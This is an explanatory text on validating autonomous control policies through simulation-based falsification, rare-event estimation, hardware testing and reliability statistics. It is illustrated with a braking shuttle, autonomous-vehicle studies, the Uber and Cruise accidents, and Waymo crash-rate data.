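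A *disturbance* is anything outside the policy that varies and can upset it, such as a gust, a sensor error or a pedestrian who steps out. The shuttle's main disturbance will be k, the fraction of the commanded braking that the brakes deliver during a stop. From 2 metres per second the shuttle needs 2.5/k metres, so it breaks the 3-metre limit when k is below about 0.833. Corso and colleagues divide the work into three tasks:

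- *Falsification* finds any disturbance that makes the system violate its specification.
- *Most-likely failure analysis* finds the most probable of all the disturbances that cause a violation.
- *Failure probability estimation* works out how often a violation will happen.

Only falsification works without a probability model of the disturbances. For the other two, we assume k is normally distributed with mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.03.

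### Falsification

Most simulation runs with random disturbances don't produce a failure. Falsification makes use of these runs too, by measuring the specification's margin, which shrinks as a run gets closer to breaking a limit. An optimiser can then search for the disturbance that gives the smallest margin.

Suppose the stop signal can also reach the shuttle up to 0.3 seconds late. The shuttle rolls at 2 metres per second during the delay, so the stopping distance is 2 × delay + 2.5/k. A simple optimiser doesn't know this formula. It changes one disturbance at a time and keeps the change if the margin falls:

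| Run | Delay (s) | k | Distance (m) | Margin | Keep the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.73 | 0.27 | Starting point |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 2.93 | 0.07 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 2.83 | 0.17 | No, go back to run 2 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 3.05 | −0.05 | Failure found |

Neither fault would break the limit alone.

In larger problems this optimiser can get stuck at a disturbance that has a lower margin than all its neighbours but is still safe. Simulated annealing, a common remedy, can escape by sometimes accepting a change that raises the margin. The probability of acceptance is exp(−β × increase), so with β = 20 it accepts an increase of 0.05 about 37 per cent of the time.

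A badly scaled margin can also misdirect the search. At k = 0.95 the shuttle's distance margin is 0.37 and its progress margin is 0.027, so the combined margin tracks only the progress property and hardly reflects the distance limit until the shuttle is about to break it. Corso and colleagues describe one solution, which is to compute the margins separately and use a second algorithm to choose which one to reduce next.

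Disturbances that change during a run make the search much bigger. If the shuttle's speed sensor can have any of ten errors at each of 50 decisions, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. *Rapidly exploring random trees* save computation by reusing partial runs. The algorithm picks a random target state, finds the closest state it has already simulated, and tries a disturbance that pushes the system from there towards the target. Later runs can continue from each new state. This requires a simulator that can restart, or replay, from the middle of a run.

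### Failures the policy could have avoided

Some failures in simulation would happen under any policy, so a failure does not always mean that the policy is bad. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, tested learned policies on tasks where an action can have several outcomes. Their algorithm looks ahead at the possible outcomes and steers the run towards those closest to an unsafe state. It found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes at random did.

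For each unsafe run, a second program searches for a different policy that would have stayed safe from the same state. If it finds one, the state counts as a bug. The program then works backwards through the run to find the *fault*, the decision that took the system from a state where it could still avoid failure to one where it might not be able to.

Suppose the shuttle that waits one second before braking makes ten decisions a second. Braking hard at 0.8 seconds would still stop it after 2.93 metres, but by 0.9 seconds the shortest possible stopping distance is 3.13 metres, so the fault is the decision at 0.8 seconds.

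Jain and colleagues also ask how many decisions would have to change to make the run safe. For this shuttle, changing one decision is enough. If it brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared for the first tenth of a second and then coasts as before, it stops after 2.998 metres. Their search for safe alternatives was often fast on their benchmark tasks, but it needs a model of what each action can lead to, so it doesn't work with a simulator that returns only final results.

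### Adaptive stress testing

An optimiser that minimises the margin may return an uninformative failure, such as brakes that deliver 10 per cent. Engineers would rather know the most likely failure. If k is the only disturbance, that failure is at k = 0.833, the failing value closest to the mean. The most likely failure is harder to find when a disturbance changes during the run.

Adaptive stress testing trains a second agent, usually by reinforcement learning, to search for failures by choosing the disturbances in the simulation. At each step, the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward for a failing run is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances. The failing run with the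 highest total is the most likely failure.

For the shuttle, let the brakes deliver k₁ while the speed is above 1 metre per second and k₂ below it, with both drawn independently from the same distribution. The stopping distance is then 1.5/k₁ + 1/k₂. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every run, the agent's totals are:

| k₁ | k₂ | Distance (m) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.63 | 0, minus the penalty |
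| 0.75 | 1.00 | 3.00 | −23.6 |
| 0.833 | 0.833 | 3.00 | −15.1 |
| 0.811 | 0.869 | 3.00 | −14.4 |

The last row is the most likely failure, about twice as likely as one with brakes that are equally weak at all speeds. Its brakes are weaker at high speed, where the shuttle covers most of its distance. The table also shows that if the penalty for not failing is only 10, the agent does best by leaving the brakes alone, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the shuttle has no failures. The penalty has to exceed 14.4, but nobody knows this threshold before the search.

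The method comes from aviation, where researchers used it to find the most likely ways that aircraft using a prototype collision avoidance system could still collide in mid-air. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes this as one of the method's most notable uses. According to the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers couldn't see the simulator's internal state and controlled it only through the seed, the number that determines all its random choices. A manufacturer can therefore let outsiders stress-test a system without revealing how it works.

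Searching only for the most likely failure can miss others that are nearly as likely. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, sampled from the whole distribution of failing runs. One of the policies they tested was a small neural network trained for a million steps to hold a pendulum upright. They disturbed the pendulum with random torques at each of 50 time steps, typically a twentieth of the motor's maximum, and counted a lean of more than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) as a failure. They started ten searches from different points so that the searches would not all find the same kind of fall. Their method found failures more efficiently than random sampling did, and in more regions of the disturbance space. It needs a differentiable simulator, which rules out many commercial ones.

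### Estimating the failure probability

The obvious way to estimate how often the shuttle overshoots is to draw k from its distribution many times and count the failures. The limit of 0.833 lies 3.89 standard deviations below the mean, so the probability of overshooting is about 5 in 100,000. For a standard error of 10 per cent of the estimate, the engineer needs about 100 failures, or about 2 million runs. That is easy with the shuttle's one-line formula, but a simulator that takes a minute per run would need almost four years.

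*Importance sampling* draws k from a different distribution, q, that produces more failures, and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose q is a normal distribution centred on 0.833 with the same standard deviation. About half the runs now fail. Each failure counts not as 1 but as

w(k) = p(k)/q(k)

where p is the real distribution. The weight is small because such values of k are much rarer in reality than in the sample:

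| k | Does the shuttle overshoot? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.850 | No | 0 |
| 0.833 | Only just | 0.00052 |
| 0.820 | Yes | 0.000092 |
| 0.800 | Yes | 0.0000069 |

The average over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the true probability if q can produce every disturbance that leads to a failure. For the shuttle, the standard error falls to 10 per cent of that probability after about 440 runs instead of 2 million.

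The best possible q would be the real distribution restricted to failures. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would give that probability exactly. But Corso and colleagues point out that constructing this distribution requires already knowing the failure probability.

A bad choice of q can be worse than none because it can increase the variance of the estimate, as Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2023) warn in *Ensuring Reliable Robot Task Performance through Probabilistic Rare-Event Verification and Synthesis*. Suppose the engineer centres q on 0.70 to be sure of seeing failures. Practically all of 440 runs fail, but almost none has a k between 0.80 and 0.833, where most real failures lie. The estimate is typically about 1 in 10 million, which is hundreds of times too low, and the engineer can't tell this from the 440 runs.

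*Multilevel splitting* avoids having to guess where the failures are. It starts with ordinary runs, keeps the 10 per cent with the smallest margins, creates new runs by making small random changes to those, and repeats until it reaches actual failures. With perfect sampling, the shuttle's distance margins would go like this:

| Stage | Margin to get below | Share of runs below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.257 | 10% |
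| 2 | 0.160 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.084 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 10% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% |

Multiplying the shares gives 0.00005. With 1,000 runs in each stage, this estimate takes 5,000 runs, which is more than good importance sampling needs but far fewer than plain sampling.

Other methods use computation to choose each run well. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, fit a statistical model to the runs so far and use its predictions to choose the next ones. Their method covers all three tasks, but some software doesn't. Scher and colleagues note that S-TaLiRo, Breach and VerifAI, toolboxes popular with academics, search for counterexamples but don't estimate how probable they are.

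### When no failure turns up

If 60,000 runs drawn from the real distribution contain no overshoot, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 5 in 100,000, because at any higher probability there would have been at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. Corso and colleagues give a more general inequality that would require about 740 million runs without a failure for the same conclusion. It is valid but very loose for rare events, so the exact calculation is better here.

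An optimiser's runs don't count towards the 60,000 because they aren't drawn at random. If it finds no failures, the engineer can only report how thoroughly it searched. One measure is *dispersion*, the greatest distance from any point in the range to the nearest tested point. If the engineer tries k at 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, the dispersion over that range is 0.025. But if the anti-lock system misbehaves only between 0.87 and 0.88, all four runs will miss it.

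### A stunt driver outside its training conditions

A J-turn is a stunt in which a reversing car spins 180 degrees and drives off forwards. Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, tested a learned J-turn controller that had succeeded in 90.11 per cent of trials under its training conditions of dry asphalt and one initial state. The controller outputs a schedule of steering, throttle and brake commands, with rules for when to switch phases.

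The researchers used hazard analysis to choose what to vary. For example, the weather sets the road's friction, and a longer wait before the start lets the car's suspension settle. They combined four kinds of weather, four waiting times, four reverse speeds at which to start steering, and three headings at which to stop the rotation. To check the test itself, they also varied the time of day and how long the run continued afterwards, neither of which should affect the result. This gave 1,152 trials in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

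The car turned to within 10 degrees of the target in 215 trials. In 20 of these it was still rotating or sliding when the controller handed over, a failure that the training objective did not penalise. That left 195 acceptable trials, or 16.9 per cent of the total. In 299 trials, the car turned less than 30 degrees. Under a looser score based only on the final heading, the worst setting ranked best.

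The fall from 90 to 17 per cent overstates the effect of weather and the initial state, because many of the trials also changed the reverse speed or the heading threshold, which are settings in the controller's own schedule. The 16.9 per cent figure is not an estimate of success on the road, because the grid gives rain and clear weather equal weight, however often each occurs. The study is good evidence that training success came from a narrow set of conditions, but it can't show how often the controller would fail in use.

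### Training the traffic to cause crashes

Road traffic is hard to test in simulation because crashes are rare and the disturbance is the behaviour of every other driver. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding cars in a simulator to make dangerous moves at selected moments, then weighted the crashes as in importance sampling. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't work because almost all the training data came from moments when no crash was possible, so they deleted those moments and joined up the rest. On a simpler task, where the surrounding cars only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps, and the training began to work.

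Each test covered 400 metres of driving on a simulated two-lane highway. Estimating the crash rate to the chosen precision took about 190 million tests in natural traffic but an average of 91,000 in trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The vehicle under test crashed in about 0.000016 per cent of tests in natural traffic and 0.32 per cent in trained traffic. Weighting the trained-traffic results brought the two estimates into agreement. The natural-traffic estimate is based on only about 37 crashes in 234 million tests, so it has a standard error of about 16 per cent.

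Feng and colleagues had the same problem as the shuttle's engineer did with q centred on 0.70. When they collected training data with the traffic policy they were training, crashes became more frequent, but the weighted estimate was too low. They fixed this by collecting the data with a separate policy that did not change.

Much of the same team has since built a complete test procedure. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they applied it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system passed 6 of 14 tests of basic skills. In a test of whole trips, covering about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, it crashed an estimated 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the average human rate. The researchers caution that Autoware.Universe may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's.

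The test also exposed faults that nobody had written a scenario for. At one small roundabout, if another car edged in at a particular relative position, the vehicle replanned its path and then froze. The developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. In another case, the vehicle's prediction software ignored traffic lights, so the vehicle stopped in the middle of an intersection to yield to a car facing a red light.

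The method depends on a guess about how the vehicle under test will behave. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software predicts which moves are dangerous by using a model of a human driver in place of the vehicle. If the vehicle fails in situations that people handle easily, the software will seldom direct traffic to create them, and the estimate will need many more runs to converge. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) introduces a way to correct such a model as test results come in, though a poor initial model still slows it down.

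### Checking the simulator

All these numbers describe the simulator, so engineers have to validate it too. The most direct check is to run the same manoeuvre in the simulator and on the real machine and compare each measurement. Chandra Shekar and colleagues did this with an instrumented Mini Cooper. The simulator matched the car on heading change, sideslip (the angle between where the car points and where it moves) and yaw rate relative to speed, but not on forces or roll. An engineer could therefore use it to check whether the car completes the turn, but not whether it stays below a roll limit. Such errors are more likely to matter in a search for failures, because the search drives the simulator towards extreme conditions such as the limit of friction, where tyre models lose accuracy.

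Simulated people need checking as well. Liu and colleagues let each simulated driver occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle, then adjusted how often each kind of error happened until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics. The resulting traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan data. This close match is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had tuned the simulator towards crash statistics. The comparison also covers only human drivers among other human drivers, and people may behave differently around a driverless car.

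The disturbance model is easy to forget, but for rare failures it can matter more than anything else. Suppose the engineer estimated the shuttle's standard deviation of 0.03 from 20 brake measurements. Even if the normal distribution and the mean are exactly right, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.023 to 0.044. At the low end the shuttle overshoots once in about 6 million stops, and at the high end once in about 260. More simulation won't narrow this range, so the engineer has to measure more brakes.

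Finally, engineers can replay simulated failures on the real system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) reports that failures found in a simulator often don't transfer. Its method runs a limited number of tests on the target system to learn where the simulator's predictions are wrong, and uses the results to choose the next tests. On driving, robot manipulation and four-legged walking tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

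### Failures a simulator cannot contain

A search can only combine disturbances that someone programmed into the simulator. The shuttle's simulator includes only k and perhaps a delay, so no number of runs will produce a hill, or a wheel that locks on ice and makes the speed sensor read zero.

Published studies have similar limits. The J-turn trials leave out actuator faults, sensing errors and other road users. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of surrounding vehicles instead of having it use its sensors, so their crash rate excludes crashes that begin with Autoware failing to detect something. Both teams state these limits clearly. Readers of a safety report should look for a similar list of limits, and ask for one if it is missing, because the reported failure probability applies only within those limits.

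A simulated run also passes if it meets the written specification, even when the policy fails in a way the specification leaves out, such as a sudden change in braking.

### Does a large enough campaign replace proof?

There are good arguments for using simulation. Corso and colleagues write that black-box testing is often the only feasible option for large, complex systems, because formal verification has to consider every possible execution. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody is likely to build a real robot that never fails, so it is more useful to know how often a robot will fail. A proof about the closed loop also depends on a plant model, as a simulation does.

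But a policy can have many clean runs and still fail often in service. Suppose 100 shuttles each make 200 stops a day. After 60,000 clean runs, the engineer can claim a failure probability below 5 in 100,000, which still allows one overshoot a day across the fleet. Failures can also be confined to small regions, as with the ACAS Xu networks, where most batches of 1.5 million random encounters with loss of vertical separation contained no near collision. An optimiser would probably find some of these failures sooner, but if it found none, that would not prove there were none.

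Unlike simulation, the proof shows that the shuttle stops within 3 metres for every k from 0.834 to 1, whatever the distribution of k. If a new brake supplier changes that distribution, the proof still holds, and the engineer only has to find out how often k falls below 0.834 with the new brakes. Without the proof, the engineer has to assume that the simulated runs didn't miss a failure in that range. That is a much bigger assumption for a drone with dozens of interacting disturbances than for a shuttle with one.

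For the shuttle, an engineer can therefore prove the limit for the range of k and use simulation to test what the proof leaves out, such as the late signal combined with weak brakes. Where the verifier returns no result, as with the spacecraft docking task, simulation may be the only evidence available before a real trial. Extra runs can reduce the uncertainty left by the missing proof, but they cannot eliminate it.

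## Validating on the real system

Proofs and simulations both rely on a model of the plant. A test on the real machine is the first check that includes effects the model omits, which for the shuttle might include rain. The proof of the 3-metre limit covers brakes that deliver between 83.4 and 100 per cent of the braking the policy commands. If wet rails reduced this to 70 per cent, the shuttle would take 2.5/0.7 ≈ 3.6 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, more than half a metre over the limit.

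The proof is still correct, because it never covered brakes that weak. Simulation would not have revealed the problem either. The engineer modelled the brakes with a mean of 95 per cent and a standard deviation of 3, so a random draw as low as 70 would occur about once in 25 quadrillion stops.

### Testing in stages

Engineers usually start hardware tests where a failure does little harm. For the shuttle, the stages could be:

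1. Measure the brakes alone on a test bench, dry and wet.
2. Connect the onboard computer to a simulated shuttle, to check the policy's timing and rounding on the real processor.
3. Run the empty shuttle on a closed track, starting slowly.
4. Add wet rails, heavy loads and slopes.
5. Drive the real route with an attendant who can pull an emergency brake.

Before each stage, the engineer should write down the stopping distance the model predicts, so that even a test the shuttle passes can reveal a mistake in the model. The table gives stopping distances in metres for two ways water might affect the brakes.

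| Starting speed (m/s) | Predicted | Brakes deliver 70% of the command | Braking never exceeds 0.7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| 1.5 | 1.63 | 2.32 | 1.96 |
| 2.0 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 3.21 |

If the brakes deliver only 70 per cent of the commanded braking, a stop from 1 metre per second ends well inside the limit but takes 43 per cent more distance than predicted. An engineer who records only "pass" will go on to 2 metres per second and overshoot. If the rails instead cap the braking, the slowest test matches the prediction, because the policy never commands more than 0.5 at that speed. Slow tests can't reveal a fault that appears only under hard braking, so the speed should rise in small steps.

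A German team staged its tests in a similar way in orbit. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned controller that points a 4.2-kilogram satellite by spinning three small wheels. The wheels could reach 16,400 revolutions per minute in simulation, but in orbit the operators first capped them at 1,000 on two axes and 500 on the third, and later raised the caps to 1,500 and 700. They ran the first tests live while the satellite was within radio contact, for at most 12 minutes at a time, and only later let the controller run unsupervised for up to 15 minutes. A separate program would switch the controller off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second.

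On 30 October 2025 the policy turned the satellite to its target in 114 seconds and held it there to within 1 degree. The wheels had faults that the simulator lacked. A wheel could take up to 20 seconds to respond to commands after being switched on, and the speed readings sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute. The policy still worked, perhaps because the team had varied the satellite's properties during training. Switching off the controller is an unusually good fallback here, since an idle satellite tumbles harmlessly and keeps charging its batteries, whereas a drone would fall.

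Djebko and colleagues judged the pointing accuracy from the same gyroscope that the controller used, because the satellite had nothing more accurate. A slow drift in the gyroscope would therefore not show up in the results. The shuttle's engineer can avoid this problem by measuring the stopping distance with a tape. If she calculates it from a speed sensor that reads 0.1 metres per second too low, her records will show that the shuttle has stopped while it is still moving slowly onto the crossing.

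### A verified racing car in a real hallway

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) describes the training, formal verification and physical testing of neural network controllers for a small autonomous racing car. The car went round a right-angle turn in a hallway at up to about 2.4 metres per second, steering with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along many rays. The researchers trained twelve networks on 21 of the scanner's 1,081 rays, six with each of two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3.

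They then tried to prove that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, from any starting point in a 20-centimetre range. Their verifier, Verisig, succeeded for seven networks and ran out of time or crashed on the other five. They also tested each network in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the modelled one, driving ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway as it was. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

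| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

With the surfaces covered, about nine in ten runs were safe, whether or not the network had been verified. In the unmodified hallway, one verified network had no safe runs out of ten, and another had only two.

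The model assumed that every ray returns the distance to the wall it hits. But a reflective surface can send the ray elsewhere, and the scanner then reports no obstacle in that direction. Several lost rays near the turn make a wall look like open space, and the proof did not cover such inputs. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays around the turn. One verified DDPG network then stayed safe in 24 per cent of runs, and one verified TD3 network in 83 per cent.

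The effort each proof took was more informative than whether it succeeded. Verisig had to cut the starting range into pieces 0.2 centimetres wide for the two verified DDPG networks, while 0.5 centimetres was enough for the five TD3 networks. A network that needs smaller pieces tends to react more sharply to small changes in its input. In the unmodified hallway, the two DDPG networks had 2 safe runs out of 20 and the five TD3 networks had 45 out of 50. Proof effort is only a rough guide, because two of the unverified DDPG networks had 8 safe runs out of 10.

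With 2019 algorithms, the researchers could not train a network that reliably handled lost rays. They could have added lost rays to the verifier's model, but only after learning that rays get lost.

### A certified drone controller in the wind

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) found a similar problem with a quadrotor drone. They compared a simple linear controller, which had a mathematical proof of stability, with two neural networks that had passed a statistical check in simulation. The check established with 99 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of runs would break a limit or score too low. By the usual calculation, this takes 459 runs in a row without a failure. Whenever a run failed, the researchers retrained the network and restarted the check.

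All three controllers did about equally well in a detailed simulator supplied by the drone's manufacturer. The researchers then flew the real drone between waypoints in an indoor cage, with and without a powerful fan blowing. The linear controller was slower in still air and failed in the wind. The network trained with noisy sensors and motors followed the course most accurately in both conditions.

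The linear controller's proof used a model of the drone that left out its nonlinear behaviour and all disturbances. The networks succeeded despite the fan, but their statistical guarantee didn't cover it either.

Curcio and colleagues also argue that the size of the region of starting states in which a policy passes the check predicts how well it will do on hardware. For the drone, this region had 224 times the volume of the one covered by the proof, which in twelve dimensions makes it about 57 per cent longer in each direction on average. Networks from the first stage of training, which had passed only on the smaller region, could not finish the course even in the manufacturer's simulator. However, the final networks had also trained for longer, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

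### An accident that followed the design

In these hardware tests the model was wrong, but a requirement can also be wrong, and then a system can do what its designers intended and still kill someone. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists this among the collisions in which a driverless car was at fault.

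According to the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching several times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's path. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

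The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Its designers had added a one-second delay before emergency braking because false alarms could make the car brake hard. The human operator was supposed to step in, but she was looking at her phone.

At about 43 miles per hour, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs roughly 26 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. The car was therefore already in the losing set when the software recognised the danger. Immediate hard braking would still have cut the impact speed to around 15 miles per hour, but the car hit Herzberg at 39. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

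An engineer could have found the assumption about where people cross by asking where people in Tempe actually cross the road, which is a validation question. A proof against the specification would not have exposed it, and neither would a track test with dummies on crosswalks.

A car from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had a comparable accident in October 2023. A human driver struck a woman and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. It was designed to pull over after a collision, but its software had misidentified where the car had hit her.

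### What a run of successes supports

If the shuttle overshoots with probability p on each stop, the chance of n clean stops in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 0.05, which is about 3/n. After 300 clean stops, the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 1 per cent. To show it is below 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 clean stops, which takes 104 days at one stop every five minutes, day and night. If the shuttle overshoots once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and she needs about 47,000 stops.

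A few hardware runs therefore support only weak claims. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent, and nine successes in ten with a rate of up to 39 per cent. Even the best racing-car networks could have had a true crash rate of one in three.

The calculation also assumes that the stops are independent and typical of real use. If the engineer makes 10 stops on each of 30 randomly chosen days, the 10 stops each day share the same weather. For failures caused by rain, she has 30 independent trials instead of 300, and the bound is about 10 per cent. If she tests only on dry days, she can't bound the rate of these failures, however many stops she makes.

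Strictly speaking, changing the policy also restarts the count. If the shuttle overshoots on stop 299 and the engineers retrain the network, the previous 298 clean stops were made by a different policy. Curcio and colleagues follow this rule in simulation, where another 459 runs are easy to do. Starting over is much harder on hardware, and engineers will be tempted to argue that a change was too small to matter.

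### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Aircraft systems have much stricter requirements than 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of 1 to 10 hours. Showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a one-hour flight would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine running continuously, or 34 years on ten thousand machines.

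Butler and Finelli also reject two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as developers fix bugs, but they found that this still takes too much testing. The other is redundancy. If one program fails once in 10,000 hours, another fails once in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a billion hours. But nobody can confirm the independence without observing joint failures, which takes as much testing as measuring the combined failure rate directly. Independence is especially doubtful for learned policies, because two networks trained in the same simulator will both lack experience of conditions it omits, such as wet rails.

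Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argue that engineers may be able to build a system that meets such a requirement without being able to demonstrate that it does. In a later review of the available methods, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the levels of reliability that engineers can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

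A fleet can quickly make as many stops as its test campaign did. Suppose the engineer initially treats every value of the failure rate p as equally likely. After n clean stops, the chance that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. The fleet of 100 shuttles, which makes 20,000 stops a day, would match a campaign of 30,000 clean stops in a day and a half, with about an even chance of at least one overshoot.

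Kalra and Paddock make the same argument about cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. Their benchmark is the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no worse, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, they would need more than 10 billion miles to have a good chance of showing it. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before cars go on sale.

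### Combining tests with earlier evidence

These calculations assume nothing is known about the policy before the first test, but the engineer may already have a proof, simulation results and brake measurements. With Bayesian statistics, she can use this evidence to state how confident she is before testing, then update that confidence with the test results. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor describes reworking Kalra and Paddock's problem in this way. He and his colleagues asked how much the driving adds to the claims developers could already make, since nobody would build a car without taking many precautions first.

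The hard part is stating the earlier confidence honestly. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start with an expert who is only partly sure of a claim and assume the worst about the remaining doubt. If an expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, the worst case is a 1 per cent chance that it always fails. The chance of failure on the next use could then be as high as 1.001 per cent.

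Clean tests help a lot here because they rule out the worst possibilities. Let x be the engineer's doubt, before any test, about whether the assumptions behind the shuttle's proof hold on the real track. If they hold, the shuttle never overshoots. If they don't, it overshoots with some unknown probability q. After n clean stops, the chance that the next stop overshoots is

xq(1 − q)ⁿ / (1 − x + x(1 − q)ⁿ)

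The engineer doesn't know q, so she uses the value that gives the highest result. This value lies between the extremes, because a large q would almost certainly have shown up in the tests and a tiny one hardly matters. If x is 10 per cent and n is 300, it is about 1 in 290.

| Confidence in the assumptions before testing | Highest chance that the next stop overshoots, after 300 clean stops |
|---|---|
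| 90% | About 1 in 7,600 |
| 50% | About 1 in 1,100 |
| 10% | About 1 in 270 |

For comparison, an engineer who starts with no idea of the failure rate would put the chance of failure at 1 in 302. So the proof adds nothing to the 300 stops at 10 per cent confidence, but makes a big difference at 90 per cent.

The result therefore depends heavily on prior confidence, which the 300 stops can't supply. Someone might have been 90 per cent sure that the racing car's laser model was right, and a walk down the hallway with the scanner running would have changed their mind. Even with 90 per cent confidence, the shuttle would need about 39 million clean stops before the highest chance of failure fell to one in a billion. The Bayesian approach greatly reduces the testing needed to support moderate claims, but showing that a system meets the strictest aviation requirements remains impractical.

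### Crash rates of driverless cars

Driverless taxis have covered almost as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's calculation required. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
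| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it has to file with the federal government. It calculates the human rates from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Because people fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human injury rate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's injury crash rate would be 74 per cent lower than the human rate instead of 82 per cent lower.

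An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, also found fewer crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. It found 64 over about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

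The results for individual cities varied much more. The rate was 35 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent standards for what drivers report to the police may explain the weaker San Francisco result.

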